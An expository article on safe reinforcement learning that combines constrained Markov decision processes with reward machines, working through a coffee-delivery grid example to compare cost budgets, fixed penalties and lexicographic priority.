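# Combining constrained Markov decision processes with reward machines for safe reinforcement learning

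## Background: decision processes, cost budgets and reward machines

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits what the agent may do. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses such a limit as a budget. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost, such as the number of objects it breaks, at or below a fixed amount. A reward machine is a small automaton that reads events from the environment and gives out reward according to what has happened so far. Both models extend the ordinary Markov decision process. Researchers combine them to set budgets for costs that depend on history, such as a cost for entering a room while carrying something.

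### Markov decision processes and Q-functions

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts in steps. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S contains the possible states and A the possible actions, and both sets are finite. The reward function is r(s, a, s′), the transition probabilities are p(s′ | s, a), and the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives the reward r(s, a, s′). The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the reward depends only on the latest transition. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing p, and usually without knowing r, so it has to learn from the transitions it experiences.

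A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected discounted return, the average over runs of

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81. Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward, and when γ is below 1 it also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

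Most of the learning methods that matter here work through the Q-function. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the values of the next:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′) ]

For an optimal policy the inner average over next actions becomes a maximum:

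Q∗(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for entering the office at the end, and γ = 0.9. From the last square before the office, stepping forward has Q∗ = 1. One square further back, stepping forward has Q∗ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while stepping back has Q∗ = 0.729, because the agent then needs three more steps to enter the office. An agent that knows Q∗ needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

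Q-learning estimates Q∗ from experience. After each transition the algorithm moves its current estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning is an off-policy method. It can learn from transitions generated by any policy, including a partly random exploring one, because its target uses the best next action according to the current estimates, whatever the agent does next. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that produces the data. The textbook example is SARSA, which replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent takes next, so transitions from another policy would bias it. The distinction matters later for counterfactual experience (a real transition replayed as if the reward machine had been in another state), which suits off-policy learners.

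Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps a separate entry for every state-action pair, visits each pair infinitely often, and uses suitable learning rates. Such a table is impractical for large problems, so practitioners approximate Q with a neural network, as in the Deep Q-Network (DQN). This approximation loses the convergence guarantee, and Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues warn in *LTL and Beyond* that DQN can even diverge.

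### The constrained problem and its budget

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while the others stay within stated limits. Reinforcement learning researchers usually turn the main objective into a reward. The problem then reads, in the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give it for a whole list of costs:

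maximise J_r(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Here c is the cost function, d is the cost budget, and E_π is the average over runs of policy π, including the random choice of starting state. If there are several costs, each has its own budget. A policy that stays within every budget is called feasible, and the problem has a solution only if at least one feasible policy exists.

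The constraint limits the average cost over runs, not the cost of the worst run. Suppose the cost is the number of broken vases, d is 0.1, and there is no discounting. A policy that breaks one vase in every tenth run meets the budget exactly, and so does one that breaks ten vases in every hundredth run and none in the others. Limiting the average may be acceptable for energy use or wear. It is a poor fit for the torque limits on a robot arm, an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, because exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. There, the cost should stay under the limit at every step, which requires other methods.

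An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but in a CMDP the budget may force the best policy to randomise. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1. On the right it can only stay, for a reward of 1. A second score equals the reward except on the move from left to right, where it is −1, and this score must average at least 0. Let γ be 0, so that only the first step counts, and let the agent start on the left in three runs out of four. Always moving right from the left state gives an average second score of −0.5, which breaks the constraint. Always staying meets the constraint but gives an average reward of only 0.25. Moving with probability one third brings the average second score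 to exactly 0 and gives an average reward of 0.5, twice that of the best policy that meets the constraint without randomising.

The optimal probability depends on how often the agent starts on the left, so unlike in an MDP, no single policy is best from every starting point. The agent still doesn't need memory, because Altman proved that a finite CMDP with a feasible policy has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided the policy may randomise.

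*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that the limit d must be on the same scale as the sum it bounds, and that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode, whereas the formula above bounds a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 after a hundred steps adds only about 0.37 to J_c, so a budget meant for the undiscounted sum would allow far more late violations than its designer intended. Discounting cost at its own rate, closer to 1, can reduce this mismatch. The CMDP in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, has a separate discount factor for cost.

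### Events, labels and the reward machine

Rules are often awkward to write in terms of environment states, because a state may be a camera image or a list of joint angles, while the rule concerns objects such as coffee and vases. The designer therefore chooses a set P of named events, and a labelling function L maps each transition (s, a, s′) to the set of events that occurred in it. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with a small office building laid out as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time in four directions. It picks up coffee or mail by stepping on the right square, delivers them by stepping into the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The events are coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations, A to D. L returns {coffee} on the coffee square and the empty set on most squares.

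Definitions of reward machines differ in how they use labels. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) applies L to states alone. Camacho and colleagues apply it to the whole transition, since an event such as a movement involves a change of state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses no labels, and its machine tests conditions on the environment state directly. In the versions with labels, the theory is based on L being given and correct. That is a substantial assumption when the state is a camera image, because somebody has to build the detector that finds the vase.

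Toro Icarte and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018 and tidied up the definition in the 2020 paper. A reward machine there is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every episode starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U. Reaching one ends the episode. F may be empty, for tasks that never end.
- δ_u, the state-transition function, takes the current machine state and the set of events that have just occurred, and returns the next machine state.
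- δ_r, the state-reward function, takes the current machine state and returns a reward function, which in turn gives a number for the transition (s, a, s′).

So the agent always faces an ordinary reward function, but the function may differ between machine states. In a *simple* reward machine, δ_r maps the machine state and current events directly to a number. Simple machines are a special case of the full definition because, for any labelling function, a full machine can reproduce the rewards of a simple one. Simple machines are also easier to draw and check.

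The standard example is a simple machine for the task of bringing coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. It has two ordinary states and a terminal one:

| Machine state | Events in the transition | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₁ (carrying coffee) | office, no decoration | terminal | 1 |
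| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₀ or u₁ | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

When the agent steps from the corridor into the office, it earns 1 if it picked up coffee earlier in the episode and 0 if it did not. The triple (s, a, s′) is the same in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can return both rewards, and the reward is not Markovian in the environment state. In a corridor between the coffee and the office, the agent should walk toward the coffee before the pickup and toward the office after it, but a policy based only on the agent's position cannot distinguish the two situations.

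The remedy is to let the agent see the machine state. Given the pair ⟨s, u⟩, the reward for entering the office is no longer ambiguous: 0 in u₀, 1 in u₁. The pairs form an ordinary MDP, with transition probabilities

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

All the randomness comes from the environment, because the current machine state and the environment's transition determine the next machine state. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and gives no further reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in this enlarged MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached. Q-learning therefore runs unchanged on estimates Q(s, u, a), but its table is larger. A grid of 100 squares with the two ordinary coffee states has 200 (s, u) pairs.

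*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) provides evidence of the same need in safety problems. Low and Kumar trained a recurrent neural network to judge from a run's history whether the run was safe, and gave the network's running summary of that history to the policy as an extra input. A policy without the summary could not fully comply with the constraint. The summary is a learned vector that is hard to interpret, whereas a reward machine's state is one of a few named situations. But their method needed only examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, while a reward machine needs either someone who can write the rule down or a method for learning the machine from data.

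Reward machines have a finite number of states, so they can express exactly the distinctions between histories that regular expressions can describe, including sequences, loops and conditions. They cannot keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened, but they can count to a fixed number. For example, a rule about the third broken vase needs only a few extra states.

### Linear temporal logic

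People often find it easier to write a rule as a formula than to draw an automaton. The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, chiefly "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), along with "next" and "until". In the Minecraft-like world that Camacho and colleagues use for their examples, the safety rule "always avoid zombies" becomes □¬near_zombie. The task goal of collecting wood and then using the factory becomes ◇(got_wood ∧ ◇used_factory), which requires that the agent has wood at some point and uses the factory at that point or later. One encounter with a zombie breaks the safety rule permanently, but no finite run can prove that the agent will avoid zombies forever. A finite run can achieve the goal, but a run that has not yet done so doesn't rule out achieving it later. Software can translate either kind of formula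 into a finite automaton, and attaching rewards to the automaton gives a reward machine. In the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Camacho and colleagues report that the tools work well in practice. The coffee task combines the goal "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office" with the safety rule "no broken decorations on the way".

### Why the two models belong together

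A CMDP measures cost separately from reward, which lets the designer set a limit in the cost's own units. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that penalties inside the reward can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantee it, and that a single number cannot cleanly express several different constraints.

The cost c(s, a) in the standard definition depends only on the current state and action. Low and Kumar list this as a limitation of the CMDP formulation, and they expect it to matter whenever the designer's state description lacks something the safety rule needs. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) describes a similar limitation of safe reinforcement learning in general, where discounted reward and cost signals have limited power to specify how behaviour should unfold over time. For example, if the agent in the office building may cross location A except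 while carrying coffee, stepping onto A should cost 0 in some runs and 1 in others. A cost function that depends only on position and action cannot express this. An engineer could add a "carrying coffee" bit to the state by hand. The machine state u₁ is that bit, with an explicit rule for when it switches on that a learning algorithm can use.

The reward machine, by contrast, handles history but has a single output, the reward. In the reward machine for the coffee task, an agent ends with a return of 0 whether it smashes a decoration or wanders about harmlessly and never delivers anything, so a learner has no reason to prefer the harmless behaviour. The machine also gives a designer no way to set a limit such as one broken decoration in twenty runs.

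The neighbouring field of multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with several rewards at once, has the same division. *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, combines two lines of research that it describes as 
having arisen separately, one from conflicting objectives and the other from temporally extended tasks. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) had already used automata for constraints. An automaton reads a translated version of each transition, and each automaton state has a cost, so the cost can depend on history while the reward remains an ordinary function of the MDP.

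Azpur's master's thesis proposal, *LTL Reward Specification in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses one machine to return both a reward and a constraint value, and calls the result a CMDP with a reward machine (CMDPRM). The agent learns each state's expected cost and expected reward in parallel. Azpur expected this to be the first use of logic and reward machines to solve CMDPs. Given the 2019 work on formal languages, that claim seems fair for reward machines but too broad for automata in general. The proposal reports no experiments, and it describes the constraint output in words without defining it formally.

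## Building one machine that outputs both reward and cost

To constrain a cost that depends on history, a reward machine needs a second output, so each edge carries a pair (reward, cost). Adding this output requires several design choices, some of which change which policy is best.

### Events, labels and edges

An agent moves around a grid with two rows of three squares, one square per action, and every move succeeds. The bottom row holds, from left to right, a coffee machine, a carpet and an office. The top row is bare floor, and the agent starts in its middle square. Its task is to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office. Each step onto the carpet incurs a cost of 1 if the agent is carrying coffee and no cost otherwise.

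The designer first lists the events. The task and the rule mention three places, so P = {coffee, carpet, office}. "Carrying coffee" is not on the list because it depends on the past, which the machine state will record. If the agent had a sensor for it, the designer could make it an event, and a machine with one state could then compute the cost.

The labelling function's output L(s, a, s′) contains coffee if s′ is the coffee square, office if s′ is the office, and carpet if s′ is the carpet square and s is not. The condition on s matters when the agent pushes against the wall below the carpet and stays where it is. The agent then incurs the cost only once, for stepping onto the carpet, whereas without the condition it would incur the cost again on every step it stays there. The designer has to choose between the two depending on whether the harm comes from entering or from staying. If labels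 depended on s′ alone, the machine would need an extra state to remember that the agent was already on the carpet in order to count only entries.

The machine itself has two ordinary states and an end state:

| Machine state | Events in the transition | Next machine state | (reward, cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | (0, 0) |
| u₀ | no coffee | u₀ | (0, 0) |
| u₁ (carrying coffee) | carpet, no office | u₁ | (0, 1) |
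| u₁ | office, no carpet | end | (1, 0) |
| u₁ | office and carpet | end | (1, 1) |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | (0, 0) |

The fifth row never applies on this floor plan, but the machine still needs an output for each of the eight possible sets of events. A missing row would cause a bug if the carpet were later extended into the office. The output also depends on the machine state before the transition. If the carpet reached under the coffee machine, the step that picks up the coffee would incur no cost, because the machine is still in u₀ when it reads the events.

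### The CMDPRM and its product CMDP

A formal definition of Azpur's CMDPRM follows easily from the one that Toro Icarte and colleagues give for an MDP with a reward machine, which lists the environment without its own reward function, the events, the labelling function and the machine. A CMDPRM adds a cost function δ_c beside δ_r, and a budget d. It also needs a distribution μ over starting states, since the average that the budget limits depends on where runs start. The whole tuple is

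⟨S, A, p, μ, γ, P, L, U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r, δ_c, d⟩

where, for a simple machine,

δ_r : U × 2^P → ℝ

δ_c : U × 2^P → [0, ∞)

and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. In the full version, δ_r(u) and δ_c(u) each return a function of (s, a, s′), so that the cost of crossing the carpet could grow with the agent's speed. With several constraints, δ_c returns a list of costs and d becomes a list of budgets.

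On each step the environment moves from s to s′, the labelling function returns the events σ = L(s, a, s′), the machine outputs δ_r(u, σ) and δ_c(u, σ), and it then moves to δ_u(u, σ). A learner needs an ordinary CMDP, and the product CMDP supplies one. Its states are the pairs ⟨s, u⟩ with s in S and u in U or F, and its actions and transition probabilities p′ are the same as for a machine that outputs only reward. Its other parts are:

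r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′)) if u is in U; 0 if u is in F

c′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δ_c(u, L(s, a, s′)) if u is in U; 0 if u is in F

μ′(⟨s, u⟩) = μ(s) if u = u₀; otherwise 0

Without the machine state, the cost is not Markovian, because the same step down from the starting square onto the carpet has a cost of 1 with coffee and 0 without.

Adding the machine state to the environment state makes both the reward and the cost Markovian. The machine starts in u₀ and updates by u_{t+1} = δ_u(u_t, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})), so the agent can compute u_t from the history. Because the environment is an MDP, the probability of each s_{t+1} depends only on s_t and a_t. Given s_{t+1}, the functions δ_r, δ_c and δ_u determine the reward, the cost and the next machine state from u_t and the current transition. The joint probability of the next pair ⟨s_{t+1}, u_{t+1}⟩, the reward and the cost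 therefore depends only on the current pair ⟨s_t, u_t⟩ and the action a_t. One machine state is enough for both outputs, provided it distinguishes any two histories that differ in future reward *or* in future cost.

Every run has the same cost at each step in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached, so a policy meets the budget in one if and only if it meets it in the other.

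The standard CMDP has a cost c(s, a) that does not depend on the next state. Averaging over next states closes the gap:

c′(⟨s, u⟩, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) δ_c(u, L(s, a, s′))

This leaves the expected total cost unchanged. A learning algorithm doesn't have to compute the sum, because the costs it samples average out to that sum.

Altman's result that a finite CMDP needs no memory now applies to the pairs. If some policy meets the budget, some optimal policy depends only on the current pair ⟨s, u⟩, though it may have to randomise. Aronis and colleagues write that, with several objectives, the best action may depend on the full history of pairs. This need not contradict Altman's result, because their planning method searches for deterministic policies, which sometimes need memory to reach a trade-off that a randomised policy reaches without it.

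The example has 6 × 2 = 12 pairs before the end state, and the agent can reach ten of them. It is never on the coffee square in u₀, because arriving there switches the machine to u₁, and it is never in the office in u₁, because arriving there ends the episode.

Two routes from the coffee square are worth considering. The short one crosses the carpet, and the long one goes around by the top row.

| Action after pick-up | Short route | (reward, cost) | Long route | (reward, cost) |
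|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | right, onto the carpet | (0, 1) | up | (0, 0) |
| 2nd | right, into the office | (1, 0) | right | (0, 0) |
| 3rd | | | right | (0, 0) |
| 4th | | | down, into the office | (1, 0) |

With γ = 0.9 and discounting from the pick-up, the short route has a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a cost of 1. The long route has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 and a cost of 0. An agent that maximized only reward would take the short route, since its return is 0.171 higher.

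Whether the designer discounts cost from the start of the episode or from the pick-up changes which policies a budget allows. Fetching the coffee takes two actions, so the short route's cost, discounted to the start of the episode, is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A budget of 0.9 for the whole episode would let the agent take the short route every time, but the same budget counted from the pick-up would not.

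### One machine or several

The machine above handles the task and the rule together. A designer could instead draw a task machine that outputs only reward and a separate machine for each rule that outputs only cost, then let software combine them. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* uses separate constraint automata for its rules in this way. Aronis and colleagues give the construction for their multi-objective reward machines, which output a list of rewards. Each state of the combined machine is a list of component states. Each component reads the events that concern it and follows its own transitions, and the combined machine outputs a list of the components' outputs.

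In the coffee example, the task machine has states u₀ and u₁ and an end state. The carpet machine has states v₀ (before coffee) and v₁ (after coffee), and in v₁ it outputs a cost of 1 when the agent is on the carpet. Leaving aside the end state, there are four combinations of states. Both machines change state on the same coffee event, so ⟨u₀, v₁⟩ and ⟨u₁, v₀⟩ never occur. Removing them leaves the two states of the hand-drawn machine.

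States can't be merged like this when the rules track unrelated events. Suppose a second rule forbids entering location A while carrying mail. The agent can pick up coffee and mail in either order, so all four combinations of "has coffee" and "has mail" occur. Camacho and colleagues give a general upper bound of m₁ × … × m_n states for a machine that combines automata with m₁, …, m_n states. Ten two-state rules about unrelated events produce 1,024 machine states, so on a grid of 100 squares the agent has more than 100,000 pairs of square and machine state to learn about.

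Aronis and colleagues avoid building states that never occur. They start from the combined initial state, work out where each set of events leads, add any new state they find, and repeat. In the worst case, the work grows with the number of combined states times 2^|P|, where P is the set of events. With twenty events, that means trying over a million event sets from each state, unless the designer can say which events never happen together.

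Software can also merge equivalent states, meaning states that give the same outputs for every possible future, but it matters that reward and cost stay separate. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, adds the outputs of several reward machines before merging states. In its extreme example, the i-th of n formulas gives a reward if one particular proposition, and no other, is true at step i. The number of states in the full product of the n automata grows at least as fast as n!, while the merged sum machine needs only about n states to track the step number. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, since the full product includes combinations that never occur. A designer can freely add rewards together before merging, because only their total matters, but combining reward and cost would be a mistake. If the machine output reward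 minus cost, the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0) would both become 0, and the cost could no longer be checked against a budget.

Separate machines are easier to check and reuse, since the carpet rule can move to another task without being redrawn. But in the construction of Aronis and colleagues, the combined machine ends as soon as any component ends, which can change the optimal policy. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with two buttons, where one machine rewards the sequence A, B, B and the other rewards B, A, A. When completing either sequence ended the episode, each optimal policy completed one sequence and ignored the other. After they replaced the end states with states that output zero and let the run continue, the optimal policies completed both. A machine for a safety rule should therefore usually have no end state, so that only the task machine can end the episode.

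### Drawing by hand or translating from logic

For a two-state machine, a table like the one above is quick to write and easy to read. For longer rules, a designer may prefer to write formulas and have software produce the machine. In Camacho and colleagues' method, the designer assigns a number to each formula, and software translates the formulas into automata and combines them into one machine. The machine outputs a formula's number whenever the history so far satisfies that formula. The method also works for cost, with the cost formulas determining a second output.

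Formulas have pitfalls of their own. For delivering coffee without breaking a decoration, Camacho and colleagues write

□¬decoration ∧ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □(coffee → □(office ↔ final))

where "final" is true only at the last step. The first two parts are the rule and the task. The third is there so that the agent doesn't collect the reward again for being in the office a second time. In a hand-drawn machine, sending the delivery edge to an end state does the same job.

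The carpet rule also requires deciding exactly what should incur a cost. One option is the formula "carpet now, and coffee at some earlier step", which, like the table, assigns a cost of 1 to each step onto the carpet with coffee. Camacho and colleagues recommend past-looking formulas of this kind for specifying rewards. The formula's automaton has three states, because an automaton that only accepts or rejects needs a separate accepting state for "just stepped on the carpet". A machine with outputs on its edges needs only two. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that putting outputs on edges never takes more states than putting them on states, and may take fewer.

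A designer might more naturally write the rule as a prohibition:

□(coffee → next □¬carpet)

Suppose a formula says that once the agent gets coffee, it must stay off the carpet from the next step on. The first violation makes this formula permanently false. De Giacomo and colleagues define "monitoring rewards", which give the agent one of four amounts at each step, depending on whether a formula is temporarily true, temporarily false, permanently true or permanently false. If a designer uses the amount for "permanently false" as a cost, the agent incurs it on every step after the first violation, whatever it does. Another option is to impose a cost for the first violation only and then move the machine to a state where being on the carpet has no cost.

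The options give different costs for the same run. Compare the short route with a clumsier one, in which the agent steps onto the carpet, goes up to the top row, comes back down onto the carpet and then enters the office:

| What costs 1 | Short route | Two crossings, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Each step onto the carpet with coffee | 1 | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 |
| The first such step only | 1 | 1 |
| Every step from the first violation on | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 |

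If the machine outputs a cost of 1 only at the first violation, the undiscounted expected cost is the probability that a run breaks the rule, so d = 0.05 means at most one run in twenty does. But after the first violation, this cost gives the agent no reason to avoid further violations. If the machine outputs a cost at every later step too, early violations add more cost than late ones, and the agent has a reason to finish quickly after breaking the rule, which few designers would intend when they write "never".

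Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, derive the safety conditions from the task formula itself. They translate the formula into an automaton and look for traps, meaning states from which no path leads to success. For each remaining state, they collect the conditions on edges that lead into a trap and negate them. This gives a list of conditions that must hold while the automaton is in that state. If the formula combines the coffee task with the carpet prohibition, the list is empty before the pick-up and contains "no carpet" after it. The designer doesn't have to write a separate constraint for each stage of the task. But once the agent has stepped on the carpet with coffee, the automaton is in a trap, and a later delivery earns nothing. This suits Manganaris and colleagues, who want no violations at all, but not a budget that tolerates some, because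 runs with tolerated violations should still be able to earn their reward.

Translating a formula can also produce an enormous machine. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a task in which the agent performs various action sequences and, on command, has to repeat one of length n that it has already performed. A formula whose length grows with n² can express this task, but the machine needs a different state for each set of length-n sequences the agent may have performed. With two actions and n = 4, there are 16 possible sequences and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of them. With n = 5, there are over four billion sets. Most safety rules are nothing like this task, but a designer who translates formulas should still check the number of states before training.

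### Whether a violation ends the episode

The original reward machine for the coffee task discourages the agent from breaking decorations only by ending the episode, so the agent loses its chance of a reward. If the machine also outputs a separate cost, ending the episode becomes optional and is often a poor choice.

Suppose stepping on the carpet with coffee ended the episode, with output (0, 1). The short route would then have a return of 0 instead of 0.9. Even an agent that ignored cost would take the long route, so d would make no difference. If the designer had set a budget of 0.5, counted from the pick-up, to let the agent cross the carpet half the time, the agent would still never cross it.

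Ending the episode at the first crossing also hides any later cost. The run with two crossings has a cost of 1.81 if it continues and 1 if it stops at the first, so the measured cost no longer distinguishes an agent that crosses once from one that would have kept crossing. When a transition ends the episode, Q-learning's target is the immediate reward with no term for the future, and a cost estimate works the same way. The agent also gets no experience of standing on the carpet with coffee. A robot in a real building needs that experience, because it has to keep operating after someone nudges it onto the carpet.

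The problem can be worse when the reward includes a time penalty. Many tasks, such as Mountain Car, give −1 per step to encourage speed. If the coffee task has this penalty and stepping on the carpet ends the episode, the long route has a return of −3.439 + 0.729 = −2.71, while stepping on the carpet at once has a return of −1. The agent therefore gets a higher return by deliberately breaking the rule, and only the budget can prevent this.

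Manganaris and colleagues describe ending runs at a violation and adding penalties to the reward as ad hoc mechanisms that tend to be brittle and ineffective in complex domains. In their robot-control experiments, their method did better than a reward-machine method that ends runs at a violation. But their method also gives the agent explicit subgoals and relabels failed runs with the goals they happened to reach, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from letting runs continue.

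Ending the episode at a violation is reasonable when the run cannot continue, for instance because the robot is wrecked, or when a single violation makes the whole run a failure whatever happens next. The edge into the end state should still output the violation's cost. In most other cases, the better default is to output the cost and let the run continue, as the carpet example does from here on.

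### Azpur's proposal

Azpur's thesis proposal is undated, but its newest references are from 2020. The project page, *Reward Specification in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, lists the thesis as in progress at York University under Yves Lespérance and Ruth Urner. No finished thesis or experimental results appear to be public, so the design described below is a plan.

Azpur would build the machine from LTL formulas that contain both the task and the constraints. To solve the resulting CMDPRM, Azpur proposes an algorithm called Constrained Learning for Reward Machines (CLRM). It would use the machine's structure to split the task into parts and learn a sub-policy for each. Off-policy learning would let it train these sub-policies in parallel. In each iteration, CLRM would also use the learned expected cost to define a set of safe states that the agent may move to. Azpur doesn't say how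 the algorithm would choose this set. A simple threshold would be too strict, since with a budget of 0.5 it would forbid the short route altogether, even though taking it half the time meets the budget.

Azpur planned to test CLRM in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated environments for constrained learning. In these environments, a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, decoy buttons and moving objects. Azpur would compare CLRM with existing algorithms on average return per episode, average total cost per episode, average cost over the whole of training, and the amount of experience each algorithm needs. Measuring cost over the whole of training is useful because an agent can incur very high costs before it learns to act safely.

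Azpur's outline calls the algorithm constrained Q-learning, which has to pick the best action from a list, but Safety Gym's robots take continuous actions. For continuous actions, Toro Icarte and colleagues switch to a method with a second network that proposes the action. Azpur doesn't say what CLRM would do. A second difficulty is that most of Safety Gym's dangers depend on where the robot is or what it is touching at that moment, which an ordinary cost function can handle. To show that a machine with a cost output is useful, the tests would need added rules that depend on history, such as a zone that is forbidden only after the robot has pressed a certain button.

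## Choosing how cost counts: a fixed penalty, a strict priority or a budget

A machine that outputs both reward and cost does not yet settle which policy is best. The designer must also decide how the two compare, and there are three common ways to do it:

- **Fixed penalty:** the agent maximises reward minus p times cost.
- **Strict priority:** the agent considers only the policies with the lowest expected cost, and picks the one among them with the most reward.
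- **Budget:** the agent maximises reward while keeping expected cost at or below d.

### The price of a carpet crossing

In the coffee example, with discounting from the pick-up, a penalty p lowers the short route's score to 0.9 − p, because the agent crosses the carpet once. The long route has no cost, so its score stays at 0.729. The scores are equal at p = 0.171, so the agent always crosses the carpet if p is lower and never does if p is higher. Discounting from the start of the episode multiplies both return and cost by 0.81, so the threshold stays the same.

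Suppose the building's manager accepts crossings in 40% of deliveries. An agent that takes the short route with probability 0.4 has a return of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.729 = 0.7974 and a cost of 0.4.

| Penalty p | Always short | Short 40% of the time | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 0.729 |
| 0.171 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.677 | 0.729 |

The 40% policy is never the only one with the highest score. At exactly 0.171, it ties with every other mixture of the two routes, so maximising the score doesn't favour 40% over 0% or 100%.

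In other problems, no fixed penalty makes the right answer even tie for best. *Position* (2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a small limit. The penalised objective cos x + c sin x is always lowest at one end of the interval. With c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and with c above 1 it is at 0, which is more cautious than the limit requires. The right answer lies between these points, so no value of c produces it. The carpet agent is better off because it can randomise between its two routes.

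A penalty can make the 40% policy the unique optimum if it applies only to expected cost above a budget d. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe policy optimisation, describes such penalties. With d = 0.4 and a penalty of ρ for each unit of excess, any ρ above 0.171 makes 40% the best crossing rate. If the excess is squared, the best rate becomes 0.4 + 0.171/(2ρ), or about 0.486 for ρ = 1 and 0.409 for ρ = 10, so the agent always exceeds the budget. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient grows without limit, and that large coefficients make learning noisier and can make the agent too cautious. A penalty on the excess is still a form of budget. It needs a value for d, and it depends on an average over runs, so the reward machine cannot output it step by step.

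In larger problems nobody knows the threshold in advance, and the usable range of penalties can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tried fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, where a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle but should stay inside a safe region. The robot collected reward but incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1, while a penalty of 5 kept costs low but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

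### Putting cost first

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines strict priority as a series of filters. The first keeps the policies that do best on the most important objective, and each later filter keeps the remaining policies that do best on the next one. The order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters tie. If low cost comes first and reward second, the coffee agent always takes the long route. Raising the reward for a delivery from 1 to 1,000 would not change that, but with a fixed penalty it would raise the penalty threshold from 0.171 to 171.

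Their version of Q-learning keeps one Q-function for each objective. On the coffee square, with coffee in hand, moving right has an expected cost of 1, while moving up and pushing against a wall both have an expected cost of 0. The agent discards "right" and picks "up" from the remaining actions because it has the highest reward value. The maximum in the learning target also covers only the remaining actions, so the reward estimate never assumes that the agent will take a discarded one. Since estimates are never exact, the agent keeps any action whose value is within a tolerance τ of the best.

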